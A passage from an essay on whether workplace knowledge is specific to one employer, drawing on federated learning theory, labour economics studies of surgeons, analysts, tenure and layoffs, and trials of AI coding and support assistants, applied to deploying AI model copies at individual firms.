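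Müller and colleagues also worked out that extra context can help only if the right answer still depends on the environment once the input is known, and the context contains information about the environment that the input does not. Their example is a system that diagnoses disease from magnetic resonance images, which differ slightly between scanner brands. If the brand is obvious from the edges of the image, telling the system the brand adds nothing. The question about account 7310 meets both conditions, since the answer depends entirely on the firm and the words of the question reveal nothing about the firm.

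### When to train one model and when to train many

Some developers might prefer to choose between a single shared model and a separate one for each customer. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves a result about this choice in federated learning, where many clients train a model together without handing over their raw data. It compares a global model, which averages all the clients' updates, with purely local training, in which each client uses only its own data.

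Their measure of how far the clients' best models lie from a common average, R², corresponds to T. If each client has n observations and there are N in total, the global model's error is at most of order 1/N + R², and the error of local training is at most of order 1/n. They also proved that in the worst case no method can beat the better of the two by more than a constant factor. The global model is therefore the best choice when R² is below roughly 1/n, local training is best when R² is above that, and either is a good choice near the threshold. In the notation used for Ruth's invoices, the threshold is T = S/n, or four observations per firm when T = 1 and S = 4.

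The theorem ignores constant factors, so it is consistent with the table, in which the combination always wins. The combination's error is never less than half that of the better simple method. It is exactly half at the threshold, where after four observations both simple methods have an error of 1 and the combination has 0.5. Chen and colleagues warn that such constants are crucial in practice. They also point out that a developer needn't know R² to choose, because it can train both ways and keep whichever has the lower test error. *Best of Both Worlds in Federated LSA* (2026) presents an algorithm for a class of linear problems that learns faster from pooling when clients are alike and matches the speed of independent learning when they are not. The algorithm does not need to be told in advance whether the clients are alike.

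The published version, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), describes the alternative as approximate and adds two results that matter more for AI products. The first is that training a global model and then letting each client fine-tune it is also optimal in the worst case, provided that the client stops at the right moment. In a simulation with five clients and 100 observations each, this method's accuracy roughly matched that of the better of the two simple methods as the clients grew less alike.

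The second result is a counterexample in which clients fall into groups that are far apart, but clients within a group are much alike. R² across all clients is large, so the theorem implies that local training is the better choice, but pooling within each group would do much better. Firms plausibly form such groups by industry, country or accounting software, and a fleet that can recognize a firm's group from its documents would benefit from pooling even where the overall T is large.

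The proofs assume a problem with a single best solution that training reliably finds, which is true of logistic regression but not of large neural networks. The model also includes no descriptions of the clients, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how much documents would reduce the difference between firms.

### The big world hypothesis

The analysis above considers only a shortage of data. The reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton add a shortage of capacity. Under their big world hypothesis, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent for many problems. The agent therefore cannot represent the best policy "even in the limit of infinite data", according to a summary of one of Javed's talks by Amii (2023), an Alberta research institute. If so, an agent of limited size should keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in and discard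 detail about the rest.

The hypothesis would imply a limit on what a fleet's shared weights can learn, even if every firm sent in all its records with its name attached. A rough count suggests that raw storage is not the tightest constraint. A million firms with 10,000 local practices each, at 100 bits a practice, come to a trillion bits, and a model with a trillion eight-bit weights can store eight times that. But those weights also have to hold everything else the model has learned, and many of the practices will have changed before the next training run.

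In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, Javed objected to products that gather data from many users and update one model in batches. He wanted to teach something specific to "my version of the model" without competing with 100,000 other people over what it should learn. One of the interviewers suggested keeping common skills in the weights and personal details in the context. Javed agreed that context could hold some of this but insisted that the weights must change too. He gave the example of people who lose their internal sense of where their limbs are, can't walk at first, and relearn over two or three years by watching their feet, though few jobs require a newcomer to relearn anything so basic. He and Sutton have an interest in the conclusion because they founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that never stop learning.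 They also admit that updating a whole model on single examples damages what it has already learned, though Sutton thinks better algorithms can fix this.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!*. They describe an agent as a program running inside its environment, so it is always smaller than the environment, and they show that in their setting any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. This result follows from the goal they give the agent, called interactivity, which rewards it for continually learning new predictions about its own future behavior. An employer who wants invoices handled correctly has a different goal, and a frozen model with good notes might meet it.

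Other researchers expect large models to converge on a common representation of reality (the platonic representation hypothesis). *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the two views. If the platonic hypothesis holds, an agent trained on a rich enough set of simulated worlds should work in the real one without further training. Even such a general agent would fail on account 7310 until its input identified the firm it was working for.

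### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that each firm's departure stays fixed. Suppose instead that a tenth of the local variance is replaced by new variation between one month-end and the next, as suppliers and staff change. With T = 1 and S = 4, the lowest possible error in predicting the next month then settles at 0.5, however long the copy stays. Without the drift, the error would have reached 0.2 after 16 months and kept falling. Bi and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which keeping data from before a change biases the estimate and discarding it makes the estimate noisier.

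The model also holds S fixed, which assumes that a copy learns only by observing month-ends, but a copy could also ask Ruth. If her answer has a noise variance of 0.04, it is as informative as 100 month-ends and reduces the error from 1 to about 0.04. A memo that states the rule has the same effect. The slow learning in the table therefore applies to practices that nobody at the firm can state, or that nobody thinks to mention.

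Local records show what people did, which may differ from what they should have done. If Ruth's predecessor always closed the books two days early out of habit, a copy trained on the ledger will grow steadily more confident in the wrong number. Pooled data would help, because a large departure from m might prompt somebody to ask whether the firm has a reason for it.

A job also involves many interdependent practices, each with its own T. Naur's programmers knew why the parts of a program fitted together, and a list of separate departures from an average would not contain that understanding. Squared error also doesn't reflect how serious a mistake is. Holding the books open a day too long irritates the finance director, while applying last month's signature limit can lead to an unauthorized payment.

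## How much of human skill is tied to one employer

The statistical model does not specify how much workplaces actually differ in what good work requires. Economists have estimated something close to the local residual in people by following workers who change employers, lose long-held jobs or work in two places at once. Their estimates also include the effects of better equipment, trusting colleagues and luck in finding a suitable job, so much of the research tries to separate these effects from what the worker knows.

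### Surgeons who operate at several hospitals

Someone who has spent ten years at a firm usually also has more general experience than a newcomer, so it is hard to tell which kind of experience makes her better. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, separated the two by studying heart surgeons in Pennsylvania. Most of these surgeons worked under contract, and in an average quarter about 30 percent of them operated at two or more hospitals. Such a surgeon has the same manual skill, training and total experience at each hospital, so general skill cannot explain why her patients do better at one than at another.

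Huckman and Pisano used records of every coronary bypass operation in the state in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. They modeled each patient's chance of dying in the hospital using the patient's condition on arrival and the recent records of the surgeon and the hospital. They then added the number of bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, counting those at this hospital separately from those elsewhere.

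Patients did better when their surgeon had recently done more operations at the same hospital. An increase of one standard deviation, about 18 operations in the quarter, was associated with a fall in mortality of 0.34 percentage points, from a predicted 1.8 percent. An increase of one standard deviation in operations elsewhere, about ten, was associated with a fall of 0.01 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for operations elsewhere is too imprecise to rule out, on its own, that each one has most of the benefit of a local one, but a direct test rejected equal benefits at the 3 percent level.

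Better nurses or equipment at a surgeon's main hospital could produce this pattern without her knowing anything special about the place. Huckman and Pisano controlled for all lasting differences between hospitals, and the result hardly changed. A surgeon's influence is harder to rule out, because one who brings a hospital a lot of revenue may get the best anesthesiologist on the staff. When they added her share of the hospital's bypass operations as a rough measure of influence, the benefit of local practice shrank by about a fifth, and its difference from the benefit of outside practice was no longer statistically significant. Huckman and Pisano call their evidence that familiarity explains the rest preliminary in the published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006).

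The surgeon and her team also learn each other's habits, but the records contain nothing about anyone else in the operating room. The design cannot distinguish a surgeon and hospital that grew used to each other from a pair that suited each other from the start.

*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* (Kc and Staats, 2012) followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts from 1999 to 2009 as they learned to perform bypasses on a beating heart, without the usual heart-lung machine. The data include 6,516 of these operations and cover most of each surgeon's learning, because hospitals had begun to use the technique only shortly before the records start. The study compares each surgeon's earlier and later patients, adjusting for the hospital and the date.

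Each operation of this kind that a surgeon had previously done at the same hospital cut the patient's odds of death by a little under half a percent. Previous operations at other hospitals did not help, and the estimate leaned toward harm. Surgeons with more outside experience also learned more slowly from their local cases. Kc and Staats suggest that a surgeon who moves between hospitals must spend effort suppressing the other hospital's routines.

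Kc and Staats also counted each surgeon's experience with older kinds of heart operation. That experience improved results with the new technique too, by almost the same amount wherever the surgeon had gained it. Surgeons seem to keep their sewing skill and judgment when they move between hospitals. The skill tied to one hospital may be a particular team's way of carrying out a procedure that hospitals have not yet standardized. Kc and Staats argue that familiarity matters more while a team is still creating its protocols. If they are right, some local knowledge is temporary and shrinks as a profession settles on common methods, a process that pooled retraining could speed up.

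### Analysts who change banks

Groysberg and Nanda (2004), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, followed investment banks' security analysts, who advise investors on companies' shares, from 1988 to 1996. They found that stars who switched employers performed worse immediately and for at least five years afterward. In the journal version, the decline was most pronounced for analysts who moved to a less capable bank or moved alone. Those who moved between equally capable banks declined for only two years, and those who joined a better bank or brought teammates showed no significant decline.

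An analyst who changes banks loses her knowledge of the old bank's people and systems, whether the new bank is better or worse. If that knowledge mattered a great deal, even a move to a better bank should have hurt her performance, unless the better bank's resources made up for the loss. So the five-year average decline is due in good part to differences in resources. The two-year slump after moves between equal banks is a cleaner estimate of how much local knowledge matters, because the analysts had similar support before and after. The result for teams suggests that part of what people call knowledge of a firm is a working relationship with a few colleagues, which analysts can keep if they move together.

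Groysberg's *Chasing Stars*, which draws on the careers of more than a thousand star analysts and over two hundred interviews, attributes much of their success to their former banks' resources, cultures, networks and colleagues. A natural decline after some unusually good years can't easily explain the differences between kinds of move, because analysts who moved to better banks should have declined too.

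### The dispute over pay and tenure

Few occupations measure individual performance as heart surgery does, so economists have mostly used pay to estimate skill. If people become more productive at their own firm as they learn its ways, and pay follows productivity, a year with the same employer should raise pay more than a year of work in general. *Labor Mobility and Wages* (Mincer and Jovanovic, 1979) attributes lifetime wage growth roughly half to general experience, a quarter to experience with one firm and a quarter to moves between firms.

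Such estimates can overstate how much long service raises pay, because people tend to stay in good jobs. Suppose two bookkeepers never get a raise, but one stays in a well-paid job for ten years and the other leaves a badly paid job after one. Comparing them would wrongly suggest that long service raises pay.

Altonji and Shakotko answered this in 1987 by using only how far a worker's tenure at a given moment was above or below its average for that job. Any advantage that lasts throughout a job is the same at every point in it, so it cannot explain why pay is higher late in the job than early. They estimated that ten years of tenure raised wages by about 7 percent (0.066 in the logarithm of the wage).

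In 1991, Topel used a different method to estimate how much pay rises with tenure. Pay growth within a job reflects both tenure and general experience, because each increases by a year every year. He therefore compared the starting pay of new hires with different amounts of experience to estimate what experience was worth, then subtracted that from pay growth within jobs. By this method, ten years of tenure raised pay by nearly 30 percent.

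Altonji and Williams (2005), in *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?*, reanalyzed the data and traced the gap to several choices. Topel had matched wages from one year with tenure from another and used a separate survey to remove the general trend in wages. The two estimating methods also differed. Altonji and Williams estimate 0.11 from the same data, or about 12 percent for ten years, and they think even that is probably too high because of the wage measure all three studies used.

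The range has not narrowed much since. Theodoropoulos and Singleton (2026), in *Returns to Tenure*, reviewed 47 published studies and found ten-year returns from about zero to nearly 30 percent, with many between zero and 5 percent. They also made new estimates from British payroll records of 154,199 full-time private-sector jobs between 2005 and 2020. A method like Altonji and Shakotko's gave a return of 5.4 log points after five years and a peak of 6.5 after about ten, followed by a decline to 4.4 after twenty. (For small changes, one log point is close to one percent.)

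They warn that these numbers can overstate or understate the value of firm-specific skill. Some of the measured return to tenure comes from skill that is useful across an industry. They cite a 1995 study by Neal of workers who had lost their jobs. Those who found work in the same industry kept much of the premium that went with their old tenure, while those who changed industries lost far more. Pooled retraining could collect this kind of skill from customers across the industry. The numbers can also be too low because a firm that has a good year raises pay and hires people at the same time. Pay is then high when average tenure is low, which hides some of the return to tenure. When Schaefer, Singleton and Theodoropoulos corrected for this among large British employers, their estimates rose by about a fifth.

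### Why pay can understate what an employee knows

Other employers will not pay for knowledge that is useful only at one firm. Suppose Ruth's local knowledge makes her 10 percent more productive than an equally able newcomer. A rival firm would offer her nothing extra for it. Her employer needs to pay her only enough to keep her from leaving, so it can keep much of the benefit.

If the worker and the importer split the return, as Becker expected, and the importer keeps 60 percent, her 10 percent productivity advantage raises her wage by 4 percent. At the same split, the British peak of 6.5 log points would correspond to a productivity advantage of about 16 percent. If the firm kept the whole return, a wage return of zero would be consistent with any amount of local skill.

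Pay can also rise without any gain in skill, as it does under seniority scales or when a firm holds back pay early on to discourage people from quitting. The tenure studies therefore set neither an upper nor a lower bound on the local residual. But they do make some large claims harder to defend, such as the claim that half of an ordinary worker's output depends on local knowledge, because so little of that share shows up in pay after ten years.

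### Workers who lose long-held jobs

Layoffs remove some of the selection problem, because workers lose their jobs through the firm's troubles rather than by choice. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) studied 2,690 people in Washington State who had spent at least six years with one employer and lost their jobs around a mass layoff between 2008 and 2010. They compared them with 13,290 long-serving workers who kept their jobs. Washington makes employers report hours as well as earnings, so the study could separate lower hourly pay from shorter hours.

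Five years after losing their jobs, the displaced workers earned about 16 percent less than the comparison group. Roughly 70 percent of that gap came from lower hourly wages, which were down by 11.5 log points and had barely recovered since the first months after the job loss.

Lachowska and colleagues divided the wage loss into three parts. Losing an employer that pays everybody more explained 17 percent of it. Another 57 percent came from losing a match, meaning whatever the worker earned at that firm beyond what the worker's and the firm's usual pay levels would predict. Neither explained the remaining 26 percent, about 3 log points.

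The match component, which accounts for the 57 percent, covers everything about the pairing of worker and employer that stayed constant, so it can't be read as firm-specific skill alone. It includes company pay rules and skills that suited the job from the start, which is Lazear's case of general skills in unusual proportions. Skill that a worker built up during the period belongs in the remaining 26 percent, along with lost seniority and any suspicion new employers feel toward someone who was laid off. But the records begin in 2002, so anything a long-serving worker learned before then would look constant and count toward the match.

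In Germany, by contrast, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining found that losing high-paying employers explained nearly all of displaced workers' wage loss, which leaves little room for matching or local skill. Lachowska and colleagues checked that differences in sample and method did not produce this contrast. They speculate that Germany's formal occupational training makes skills less specific to one job.

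### What a death costs the firm

A worker's wage may leave out much of what her firm would lose without her. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) studies that loss using about 34,000 sudden deaths of employees at small German firms, most of which had no reason to expect them. It excludes anyone who had been hospitalized or ill for a long time in the previous five years, and compares each firm with a similar one where nobody had died.

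In a labor market without friction, a firm that lost its bookkeeper would hire another of equal value at the going wage, and nothing would change for the colleagues. If outsiders are worse substitutes, the firm needs its remaining staff more and will pay to keep them. After a worker died, colleagues' pay did rise, by about 0.6 percent in the following year, and they became slightly more likely to stay. Over five years the raises came to €4,241 per firm, or about 13 percent of the dead worker's annual earnings. The firms hired 0.4 extra people in the first year and 0.23 in the second, so they took a while to fill the gap.

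The details fit an explanation based on local knowledge fairly well. Raises went mainly to colleagues in the same broad occupation, who could cover the missing person's work. The death of someone with under five years at the firm had no statistically significant effect on colleagues' pay, while the death of someone with more than ten years had a significant effect even in the long run. A manager's death, by contrast, tended to lower colleagues' pay, especially in other occupations, as if their own work had become less productive. The sample of managers was small, though, so these estimates are uncertain.

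Coworkers might also have earned more because they worked longer hours, or because a death opened up promotions. Jäger and colleagues saw no shift from part-time to full-time work, and concluded that promotions could explain only part of the raises. Fitting an economic model to the results, they estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 percent of a year's salary. The lower figure assumes that some of the raises were payment for longer hours. In surveys, recruitment and training costs usually come to about one month's pay.

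The higher estimates include the costs of searching for candidates in a thin local market, training the person hired and giving raises to keep everyone else from leaving, as well as the loss of what the dead worker knew. Jäger and colleagues conclude that these costs hold wages below what an employee is worth to the firm. They also cite Isen, who found that after a worker's death a firm's revenue fell by more than its labor costs.

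### The size of the gap, and how long it lasts

The surgeon data allow a rough estimate of how much skill is tied to one hospital. Surgeons in the Pennsylvania data averaged 32 bypasses a quarter. If a surgeon did all 32 at one hospital last quarter and then operated at another, Huckman and Pisano's coefficients imply that her next patient's odds of death would be about 40 percent higher than if she had done the 32 at the second hospital, or about 29 percent higher after allowing for influence. From a baseline of 1.8 percent, mortality would rise to between 2.3 and 2.5 percent. This estimate assumes that the effect holds at the extremes, which nobody has checked.

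Whether that gap is large depends on how it is measured. More than 97 of every 100 patients survive in either case, so local familiarity increases the number of successful operations by less than 1 percent, but it prevents more than a fifth of the deaths. The reduction in deaths matters more in jobs where a single error can do serious harm.

| Workers | Estimated local advantage | Evidence on how long it takes to build |
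|---|---|---|
| Heart surgeons | Odds of death 29 to 40 percent higher without local practice | Months to years, depending on how often they operate |
| Star analysts moving between equal banks | A clear drop in performance | Two years |
| Full-time private employees in Britain | Up to about 6.5 percent of pay | Mostly within five years |
| Long-serving workers laid off in Washington State | At most about 9 percent of hourly pay | Hourly wages barely recovered in five years |
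| Employees of small German firms | Replacement costs of 65 to 278 percent of a year's salary | Staffing was back to normal by the third year |

The Washington figure is the total wage loss minus the part due to better-paying employers. All the pay figures may understate productivity, because firms keep part of the return. The German figure is a one-time cost, so it cannot be compared with the others as a percentage of output. Spread over ten years of employment, it comes to between 6.5 and 28 percent of salary a year, and the lower end is close to what the pay studies suggest.

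How long local skill takes to build is even less certain than how much of it there is. The most direct estimate, two years, comes from the analysts, and that is a long time for people who were already excellent at the job. The German firms' recovery time partly reflects how long it takes to find a replacement. For the beating-heart operation, the same-hospital rate that Kc and Staats estimated implies that a surgeon needs about 150 operations to halve the odds of death, and the average surgeon in their data did 92 in ten years. The 150 operations include learning the technique as well as learning the hospital. About four-fifths of the peak British pay gain comes in the first five years, which could reflect a skill that people acquire quickly at first or a pay scale with its steepest steps at the bottom.

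### When the newcomer is an AI model

Some of what slows people down in a new job would not slow a copy of an AI model. An analyst in her first months at a new bank has to read old reports, learn the databases and find out who covers which company, all while doing her job. A copy could do the reading in minutes, so if most of the two-year slump comes from catching up on written material, it could shrink to almost nothing. Fast reading would help less in the surgeons' case, because little of what they learn about a team is on paper. Huckman and Pisano cite research showing that practiced surgical teams often work with very little talk.

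The human figures also include gains and losses that would not apply to copies of an AI model. Employers would not be suspicious of a copy because it had been laid off, and they would not have to find a scarce applicant to get one. A copy also would not have to suppress one hospital's habits while working in another, if each copy kept its own notes. Pooled retraining could remove this last advantage through interference. The surgeons who learned more slowly after practicing elsewhere may be a human example of this.

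The estimates may be too small in other respects, because people learn a lot by being present. Colleagues correct a newcomer in the corridor, for example, and a copy that receives only tickets and emails would miss those corrections.

Almost all of these researchers also studied one person leaving while everyone else stayed. The visiting surgeon worked with nurses who knew where things were, and the German firm that lost its bookkeeper still had colleagues who remembered how she did the accounts. A firm that replaced its whole accounts department with AI copies in the same month would lose everyone's knowledge at once, including what they had relied on one another to remember, and nobody would be left to tell the new system about the mezzanine.

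## People working with AI: trials and payroll data

Many people who have spent years learning one workplace now work with an AI model that was not trained on data from it. If local knowledge matters a great deal, the model should help these people less than it helps newcomers. Researchers have found versions of this pattern in randomized trials, in a firm that introduced AI in stages, and in payroll records, but it can also have other causes.

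### Developers in repositories they knew well

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, run by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average they had worked for five years on their project's repository, its store of code and past changes. The typical repository was ten years old and held more than a million lines of code.

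Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because developers listed the tasks before the flip, producing more code with AI could not by itself make them look more productive. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were near the frontier in the first half of 2025.

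Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39 and 38 percent. People's impressions of AI at work can evidently be wrong by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason for caution about Patel's rating of five out of ten for his transcript tools. His rating could as easily be too low as too high.

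Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was overconfidence in the AI, which the developers could have ignored and presumably would have if they had known it was slowing them down. Two others were the size of the repositories and the unreliability of the AI's suggestions. The last two concern what the developers knew.

Several developers said the models lacked undocumented knowledge of the code. One complained that AI, like a new contributor, "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another said the model did not know that one odd line had to stay because of an old compatibility problem, and that such knowledge was very hard to provide as context. This is another example of Naur's point about reasons, since the code contains the line but not the reason for keeping it.

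Other failures involved standards that a model could have read. In a separate preliminary test on some of the same repositories, AI agents working alone often got the core of a change right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the style rules. METR's *Notes* report a similar result from March 2026: project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

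The evidence on familiarity is weaker than it first appears. Before each task in the later part of the trial, developers rated how much experience they had with that type of task. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well, and on tasks they could complete from memory. But expertise in a type of task, such as writing tests for web pages, may carry over to other projects. All 16 developers knew their repositories well, so the trial has no outsiders to compare them with. Becker and colleagues infer the role of repository knowledge partly from earlier experiments, in which programmers doing small, self-contained exercises worked 21 to 56 percent faster with AI, but those exercises differed from the METR tasks in many other ways. The researchers also warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subsets of tasks.

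At least one maintainer has learned something about his own repository from an AI. He asked Cursor how the project, whose million lines are too many for anyone to remember, tested a certain kind of change, and it found a helper function he hadn't known existed.

### How far newer models have overtaken the 2025 result

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now cut task time by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and METR considers both unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they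 did not want to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks the true savings were larger, since the missing developers and tasks were probably the ones AI helped most.

The returning developers went from a 19 percent loss to an 18 percent saving within a year, while their tacit knowledge of their projects presumably stayed in their heads. If that change is real, better general ability and tools made AI useful to them without anyone writing that knowledge down. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. If large, old repositories were the main obstacle, the new recruits should have gained more than the returning developers, but their estimated gain was smaller. The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the difference.

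Later evidence points to bigger gains, although none of it repeats the original comparison. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April, and their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts the size of these estimates. Its staff checked the public output of two people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value and concluded that both had exaggerated. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents had plausibly more than doubled what each researcher achieves, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence about the company. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the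 redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The 19 percent slowdown was measured with models from early 2025 and is out of date. AI now very probably speeds up experienced developers working in their own repositories. The size of the speedup is unknown, because the developers best placed to show it are no longer willing to work without AI.

METR has responded by changing the experiment. In the pilot described in its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This design doesn't ask anyone to give up AI or let participants choose tasks that suit it. But because METR set the task, the design leaves out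 the years of familiarity that made the 2025 trial informative about local knowledge.

Company records suggest where that knowledge may still matter. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, the delay came from code review, where a colleague checks a change before it enters the shared code. Reviewers took longer, commented more and sent back a larger share of changes. Reviewers often know why a system is built as it is, and that knowledge could be what makes their time scarce. They could also have more code to read, or worse code, and the bottleneck alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

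### A support desk that learned from its best agents

Unlike the model in the METR trial, the AI assistant in *Generative AI at Work* had learned about the specific workplace. In that paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 human customer support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave the assistant to different groups at different times, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant followed each text chat and suggested replies and technical documents, which the agent could use or ignore.

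The assistant's maker started from a general language model and trained it further on the company's past chats. The data included whether each chat had solved the customer's problem, how long it took, and whether the agent was one of the company's top performers. Training favored the kinds of replies associated with good results. As with other ways around Polanyi's paradox, the best agents did not have to explain what they did.

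In the 2023 version of the study, agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained 34 percent, while the most experienced and skilled gained almost nothing. The version published in 2025 adds that the quality of the top agents' work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

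Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond concluded that the assistant was spreading the best agents' tacit practices to everyone else. In the chats, the wording of less skilled agents moved toward that of skilled ones, which supports this conclusion. Agents who had used the assistant also kept some of their advantage during outages, so they seem to have learned from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of AI in Alibaba's customer service, more cautiously describes this evidence as consistent with the spread of effective practices.

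The top support agents gained little because the assistant, trained on what they did, had little to teach them. METR's developers, by contrast, said the AI lacked what they knew. So a finding that AI helps beginners more than experts does not by itself show that experts know something the AI doesn't.

All of this pooling happened inside one firm. The agents sold and supported the same products, and the company could use all their chats without needing a competitor's data. Some of what the assistant learned must have been general, such as how to calm an angry customer or which diagnostic question to ask first. Other lessons, such as how to fix a fault in one of the company's own products, would be useless at another company's help desk. The study does not show how much of the 14 percent gain came from each kind. Finding out would require installing the assistant at an unrelated company, or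 training one on other companies' chats and trying it at this one. If the assistant trained elsewhere worked almost as well, pooled retraining across companies could supply most of the gain.

The dataset was also unusually large, at about three million chats. Even so, the assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, because agents already knew how to handle the common ones and the rarest had too few past chats for the model to learn from. Ruth's accounts office goes through only a few dozen month-ends in three years, so much of her local knowledge would concern the rarest kind of problem, where the assistant did worst.

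### Younger and older workers in payroll records

In jobs exposed to AI, US employers so far seem to have cut back on young workers rather than experienced ones, even though AI might reduce the need for experienced workers by spreading what they know. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It ranks occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could plausibly help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was thus 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Workers over 30 showed no comparable gap.

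Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which schools and manuals teach, and complements tacit knowledge, which workers gain through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. On this reading, experience protects older workers because AI hasn't acquired their tacit knowledge.

Several other explanations would produce the same pattern. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and firms that cut back usually stop hiring first, which hurts people who don't yet have jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing young workers' employment in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, adjusting for other differences between those occupations.

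| Difference between occupations held constant | Change in employment at ages 22–25, most exposed relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates do little to explain the gap in these figures, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. But the measure of rate sensitivity relies on shocks before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how rates affect office work.

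Over-hiring during the pandemic is a stronger rival explanation, since exposed occupations did boom and then shrink. Relative to the least exposed jobs, employment of young workers in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The fall undid the boom, which was over by late 2022, and then took relative employment about 17 points below its old level. A correction after over-hiring should have stopped near that level. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also changes the estimate only slightly, so cuts by software companies can't fully explain the decline.

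Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This is hard to interpret. Graduates' employment may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may replace what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

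Evidence from outside ADP is mixed. A national household survey shows a gap of only 2.2 points for 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 in the ADP records, although the two agree closely for professional, information and financial services. Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Danish administrative records through 2024. In American résumés and job postings, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms adopting AI hired fewer junior staff. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect, and the ADP records are better evidence that an age gap exists than of what caused it.

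### Whether experience means local knowledge

Even if AI did cause the gap, it would still be unclear whether tacit knowledge protects older workers and whether that knowledge is local. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations for tacit knowledge mainly by how much work experience and on-the-job training they require, along with activities such as coaching others and resolving conflicts. Mid-career and senior employment grew faster in high-scoring occupations, even after adjusting for education. But workers can take mechanical knowledge and skill at settling disputes to another employer, so these, like most of Polanyi's examples, are tacit but not local.

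The comparisons also group workers by age, not by time with an employer, so a 45-year-old bookkeeper who joined last month counts the same as one who has been there for twenty years. A test for local knowledge would compare workers of the same age and occupation but different tenure, to see whether the longer-serving ones fared better as their employers adopted AI.

Among people who stayed with the same firm, base pay rose more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI. Among older people starting new jobs, it rose slightly faster in the more exposed ones. If AI were making local knowledge more valuable, the people who stayed should have benefited, since new hires have none. The pattern fits better with general experience becoming more valuable. This is weak evidence because the differences are small, the data omit bonuses, and a firm can keep most of the return to skills that no rival would pay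 for.

A simpler reason older workers might seem protected is that they already have jobs. Dismissing people is much more expensive for an employer than leaving a vacancy open, and it damages goodwill. A firm that expected AI to replace its accounts staff within three years might stop recruiting now and keep Ruth until then. Its payroll would look the same as that of a firm that considered her irreplaceable.

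### What happens when nobody is there to help the AI

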